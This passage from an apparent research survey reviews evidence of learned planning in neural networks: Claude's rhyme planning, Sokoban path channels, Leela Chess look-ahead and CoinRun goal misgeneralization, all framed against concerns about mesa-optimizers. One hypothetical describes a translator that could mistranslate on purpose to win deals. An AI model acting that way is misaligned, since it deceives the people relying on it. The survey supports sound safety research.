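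To see how the model produced this line, the researchers built a second model that imitates the first but uses 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable word or idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that led to "habit". Intervening at any other position had no effect on the last word. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the corresponding word in 70 percent of cases.

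The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. This is backward planning on a very small scale, from the end of the line to its middle.

The evidence that the plan affects the line is strong, because the line changed when the researchers changed the plan. It is less certain how often the model plans this way. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features. Their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

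It is also unclear whether the model searches for its rhyme. It had at least two candidates at the line break, which a search requires. But it might retrieve rhyming words from the sounds at the end of the first line, much as one would with a rhyming dictionary, and use the strongest candidate. The experiments don't show the model generating several lines and comparing them.

Prediction rewards this sort of foresight even though the training text is fixed. One of the researchers gave a smaller example in a comment under *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, the model must write "An" before "astronomer", so it has to predict the second word to get the first one right. In training, such foresight only helps the model predict what a writer has already written. When the model generates its own text, each word is added to its prompt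 and limits what can follow, so the same foresight works as a plan.

Compared with the regression network, Claude looks further ahead and its output affects its later inputs. But the plan found here covers only which words to write, up to the end of the line. It is not evidence that the model is optimizing the poem for some effect on the reader.

### Training data that would favour acting

Variety in the required solutions favours a general procedure, whether that means fitting a new weight vector in every prompt or exploring a new maze in every trial. Duan and colleagues make the same assumption. They require different environments to call for different strategies, and argue that their network must therefore adapt. Since variety favours both kinds of procedure, a developer can't use it to predict whether a network will learn to optimize over data in the prompt or over states of the world.

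Feedback from outputs to inputs makes a large difference. In a regression prompt, the network's answers don't affect the examples that follow, so it can't improve its score by influencing them. In a maze, every step changes what the network sees next. Feedback matters more if the score adds up results over a long period, because an action can then be worth taking solely for its later consequences. It also matters whether the system has to obtain information for itself. Regression examples are supplied in the prompt, but a system has to search for a hidden key.

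For systems trained only to predict, it matters most whose behaviour the data record. Lists of number pairs contain no actions. Expert play contains good actions but little trial and error, and learning histories contain both. Ordinary text also records some trial and error, as when someone on a forum tries one repair after another until a machine works. These records are much less regular than the histories that Laskin and colleagues used.

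A procedure learned in a dark room of 81 squares is also little use elsewhere. If a network is trained in environments with real websites, shops or computer systems, what it learns about reaching its goals is more likely to work outside training, which is the case that most concerned Hubinger and colleagues.

A developer can introduce several of these features without changing the job. Suppose a company scores its translator on how accurately it translates each business letter in a set collected in advance. Affecting the buyer would not improve the translator's score. Now suppose the company scores it on whether the deal has closed after ten letters. A slightly inaccurate translation of the second letter might lead the buyer to reveal a price limit, and that information could be worth the loss of accuracy for the same reason that the eleventh slot machine was worth a pull. The service would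 still accept letters and return translations, so its input domain and output format would look as narrow as before.

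## Planning inside networks trained on a single game

Games should favour planning because an early move can decide the result much later. Playing one game is also a narrow task with a huge number of instances, which is where Hubinger and colleagues expected learned search. The most detailed evidence comes from chess and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

### A puzzle with irreversible moves

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small grid with walls and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck and the level is lost. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) describes networks trained by reinforcement learning on 900,000 generated levels, each with four boxes. The main network stores a set of numbers for each square of the board and updates them from the numbers of neighbouring squares, using the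 same rule for every square. It has three layers, which run three times before every move, and it keeps its numbers from one move to the next. No part of the network is designed to predict the result of a move or compare moves.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 percent of new Sokoban levels of ordinary difficulty. Three networks with planning structures built into their design solved between 56 and 84 percent. The network could hardly have memorized solutions to its 900,000 training levels. The median solution is 30 moves long, according to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), and each move is one of four directions, or 2 bits, so the solutions would take about 54 million bits. The network's 2 million weights take up about 65 million bits in the usual 32-bit format, and that space would also have to hold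 the information needed to recognize each level.

Success on new levels is still weak evidence of planning, because a network with about 26 times as many weights and no memory between moves solved 96 percent of them. Guez and colleagues therefore also tested whether their network could use extra time. They made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more rounds of computation on an unchanged board. This raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent, but it did not help a simpler recurrent network.

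### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of this design. They count a network as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained probes that receive only the 32 numbers a layer holds for one square. One probe was trained to predict whether a box would ever leave that square and in which direction, and another to predict whether the player would step onto it and from where.

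These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of the answer. The predictions for the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player wait for five steps, the routes became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation.

To find out whether the network uses these routes, the researchers built 200 simple levels where the player can walk a short or a long route, and another 200 where the player can push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers added the pattern that the probe reads as "never" at the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the direction that leads along the long route at the start of that route. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network solved by the long route. For comparison,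 they also added random patterns of similar size.

| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe patterns | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, random patterns | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe patterns | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Changing the network's information about its future moves changes what it does for the rest of the level, so the network uses that information as well as containing it.

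Networks are easier to control on handmade levels than on ordinary ones. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used similar interventions on difficult standard levels and redirected a box as intended in 49 percent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when success meant producing any of the three alternative directions without an obvious dead end. Interventions on the player's route worked in only 7 percent of cases, or 21 percent by the more generous count. The plan seems to consist mainly of box moves, with the player's route following from them. A probe could predict more than 90 percent of box moves 50 steps ahead.

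The same researchers found that giving the network six waiting steps of extra thinking time raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait, before its plan covered the rest of the level.

The researchers also noticed that the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step slightly reduces the reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, and about three quarters of the early ones disappeared when the researchers provided six waiting steps. When they trained new networks with a "do nothing" action that had a smaller penalty, it replaced much of the circling. The plan also improved faster during circles than at comparable moments. Training had evidently rewarded delays whose only benefit was giving the network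 more time to compute before an irreversible push.

### How the plan forms

Some of the same researchers worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They found that single numbers in the network stand for directions at particular squares. For example, a high value of the "right" number at a square means that a box there will go right. They call these sets of numbers path channels, which can be read without a probe.

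Suppose a target lies three squares to the right of a box and two squares below it. The plan then forms roughly as follows:

- The "right" and "down" numbers become active next to the box and next to the target.
- In each round, the activity spreads to further squares, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. It spreads to the square where a push would take the box, so the spreading rules contain part of a model of what moves do.
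- A wall produces negative values, which travel back along the route and cancel it.
- If two routes remain open, "right" and "down" suppress each other at the box's square until the stronger one wins.

To test this account, the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier rounds, and the solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for 37 randomly chosen path channels. The researchers found the same main components in four other networks trained from different starting weights.

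The 2024 paper had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. It defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. The researchers had found no sign that the network assigned a value to each plan, and the benefit of extra time did not depend on how many positions A* would have examined. A year later they identified two routes that were active at the same time and the connections that select between them. Failing to find search inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network does not search, even when it is small and the researchers know it well.

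Taufeeque and colleagues claim that an "agentic" mesa-optimizer exists. They contrast it with regression networks, which only fit data. The claim is reasonable if a learned optimizer is a network that improves a candidate solution while it runs. It is less clear that the network meets the stricter definition of Hubinger and colleagues, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The numbers that represent the route also serve as a rough score for it, with targets raising the score and obstacles lowering it.

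That score differs slightly from the reward in training. The reward falls with every step, but the strength of a route's activity doesn't depend on its length. The network usually chooses short routes because their two ends meet first. The researchers used this difference to make the network choose the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless, but they could describe it only because they had found where the network stores its plan.

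### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a network with a search written by programmers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network receives one position and rates every legal move in a single pass through 15 layers, and it still reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a transformer that keeps separate values for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for information about a future move at the square where the piece will land.

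In one of their puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. A player who looks ahead chooses g6 because of what will happen on h4. The researchers tested in several ways whether the network does something similar:

- A probe that knew the first move's square could predict White's second move from the network's values in 92 percent of puzzles. On an untrained copy of the network it managed 15 percent.
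- They replaced the values for one square with values from a slightly different position. At the square of White's second move, the average effect in layer 10 was like a fall in the right move's probability from 50 to 13 percent. For the most influential of the squares not directly involved, it was like a fall to 37 percent.
- One attention head carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Setting that single link to zero reduced the right move's probability at least as much as a fall from 50 to 18 percent in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
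- Some heads follow the way a particular piece moves. When the researchers stopped these heads from passing on what the piece could do from its future square, the effect was at least that large in 60 percent of puzzles.

The last test is the most informative. The first two results would look much the same if the network had recognized a familiar attack and recalled both of its moves together, but such a network would have less use for working out what the rook could reach from h4.

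These results apply to about 22,500 puzzles, which the researchers selected from 900,000 because Leela's network solved them and a weaker network did not. The researchers also followed only the best line of play, so they do not claim that the network compares several lines. The network was trained to reproduce, in one pass, moves that an earlier version of Leela had chosen with the help of its search program. The Sokoban networks were not trained on moves found by search, which makes them better evidence that a game's rewards alone can lead to planning.

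Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed the network's look-ahead further and found traces of the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the probe was much less accurate for that move than for earlier ones. The mechanism also varied with the position. The attention head that matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved mattered less in other puzzles. In a set of 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play, disturbing the squares of one line often led the network to choose the other. This suggests that the network considers more than one line, although it could also have recognized two promising moves separately.

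### Pattern judgement as the rival explanation

Strong players often see a good move at once. A knight that attacks two pieces at the same time makes a recognizable shape on the board, and a network could learn thousands of such shapes without looking ahead. In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on position evaluations from Stockfish, another chess engine, and it played very well with no search program outside the network. Jenner and colleagues point out that this transformer is similar to Leela's in design and strength, so it may have learned to look ahead internally. Its playing strength alone doesn't show whether it does this or relies only on pattern judgement.

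The two explanations can also both be true. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final answer was wrong. In nearly half of them, the right move led to a forced checkmate. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the network was looking ahead as usual and then discarding the result.

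About 87 percent of the puzzles required a sacrifice, but the network mostly chose a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that it had learned to prefer safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they reduced the weight that a late layer gave to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Leela's own search would have put 93 percent of its weight on the right move, so the training objective did not cause the errors.

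This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to predict a system's behaviour by looking inside it. Jenner's interventions establish that look-ahead exists and affects the output, but not how often it decides the move. A developer who found a planning mechanism in a network would know that the network can plan, but would still need to test what it does. Nor would short-sighted moves prove that a network can't plan.

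### How many levels a game needs

When a game's levels are generated, researchers can vary how many a network trains on without changing the task. Guez and colleagues trained networks to play Sokoban on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. With 10,000 levels, their main network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer that runs once per move.

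The larger Sokoban network has only about a sixth more weights than the smaller one but does about three times as much computation, so it can work on solutions for much longer without having much more room to store them. This may explain why the result is the opposite of what regression might have suggested, since enlarging a small transformer there raised the number of rules it needed before it used a general method.

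Networks trained on 1,000 levels did worse, even on those same levels, than networks trained on a larger set. Storing 1,000 solutions takes only about 60,000 bits, so a lack of storage space can't have been the problem. In reinforcement learning, a network has to find a solution before training can reinforce it. Guez and colleagues think a larger set helps because it contains more easy levels from which to progress to hard ones. Restricting the variety of a game can therefore produce a network that is poor at both planning and remembering solutions.

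These experiments don't give a threshold for planning like the one for regression. Guez and colleagues counted solved levels but did not look for plans inside the networks trained on fewer levels. Bush and colleagues followed one network through training and found that plans became readable at about the time extra thinking began to help, but they varied the length of training, not the number of levels.

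CoinRun, which Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is a simpler game for the same purpose. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and collects a single coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply is unlimited and researchers can count exactly how many levels a network has seen. With enough levels and training time, Cobbe and colleagues' networks learned to play nearly perfectly on all levels.

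### The misplaced coin

CoinRun has thousands of different levels, but the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" earn the same reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained a network on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The network still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is a real case of the problem that Hubinger and colleagues had illustrated with red doors.

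A success rate can hide a network's failure to learn the intended goal. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes a network trained on 100,000 levels that still collected the coin in 59 percent of levels after the coin was moved. A program that only moved right, jumping or dropping at intervals, collected it in 55.5 percent, because the coin was often in its path. The trained network's small advantage may come entirely from dodging monsters and lava.

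A set of 100,000 equally likely levels has about 16.6 bits of entropy in layout and none in the coin's position relative to the end of the level. More levels of the same kind would increase only the layout entropy. Langosco and colleagues therefore trained a series of networks with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Networks trained with a larger share of these levels ignored the coin less often.

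The coin doesn't have to appear everywhere in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with the coin spread over the last fifth of the level, and the resulting network also found coins everywhere else. Even this limited variation makes running to the end a worse strategy than going to the coin, so training favors going to the coin. However, a developer has to think of the alternative goal before adding variation to rule it out, and a more complicated task may have many such goals.

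Running right and jumping over obstacles in CoinRun may take only quick reactions and no planning, so a network can competently pursue the wrong goal without being a learned optimizer. Varying the layouts makes a general skill worth learning, while varying where the reward lies helps determine what the network uses that skill for.

### Plans that stay within the game

The plans in these networks are about squares, boxes and pieces. Each path channel in the Sokoban network stands for a direction at a square of the grid, and the network outputs one of four moves. Researchers have found nothing in these networks that represents the computer they run on or the people who train them. More search would make them better at Sokoban or chess, and a wrong objective would at worst make them lose a game.

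Within the game, the planning carries over to unfamiliar cases. The Sokoban networks were trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced their network's output stage so that it could accept other sizes, and it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both directions. On long zigzag corridors it succeeded up to 15 by 15 and failed beyond that, however long it waited. In 2025 they made the weights that extend a route 1.4 times as large, and the network solved a 40 by 40 level. The original weights had been too weak to keep such a long route active.
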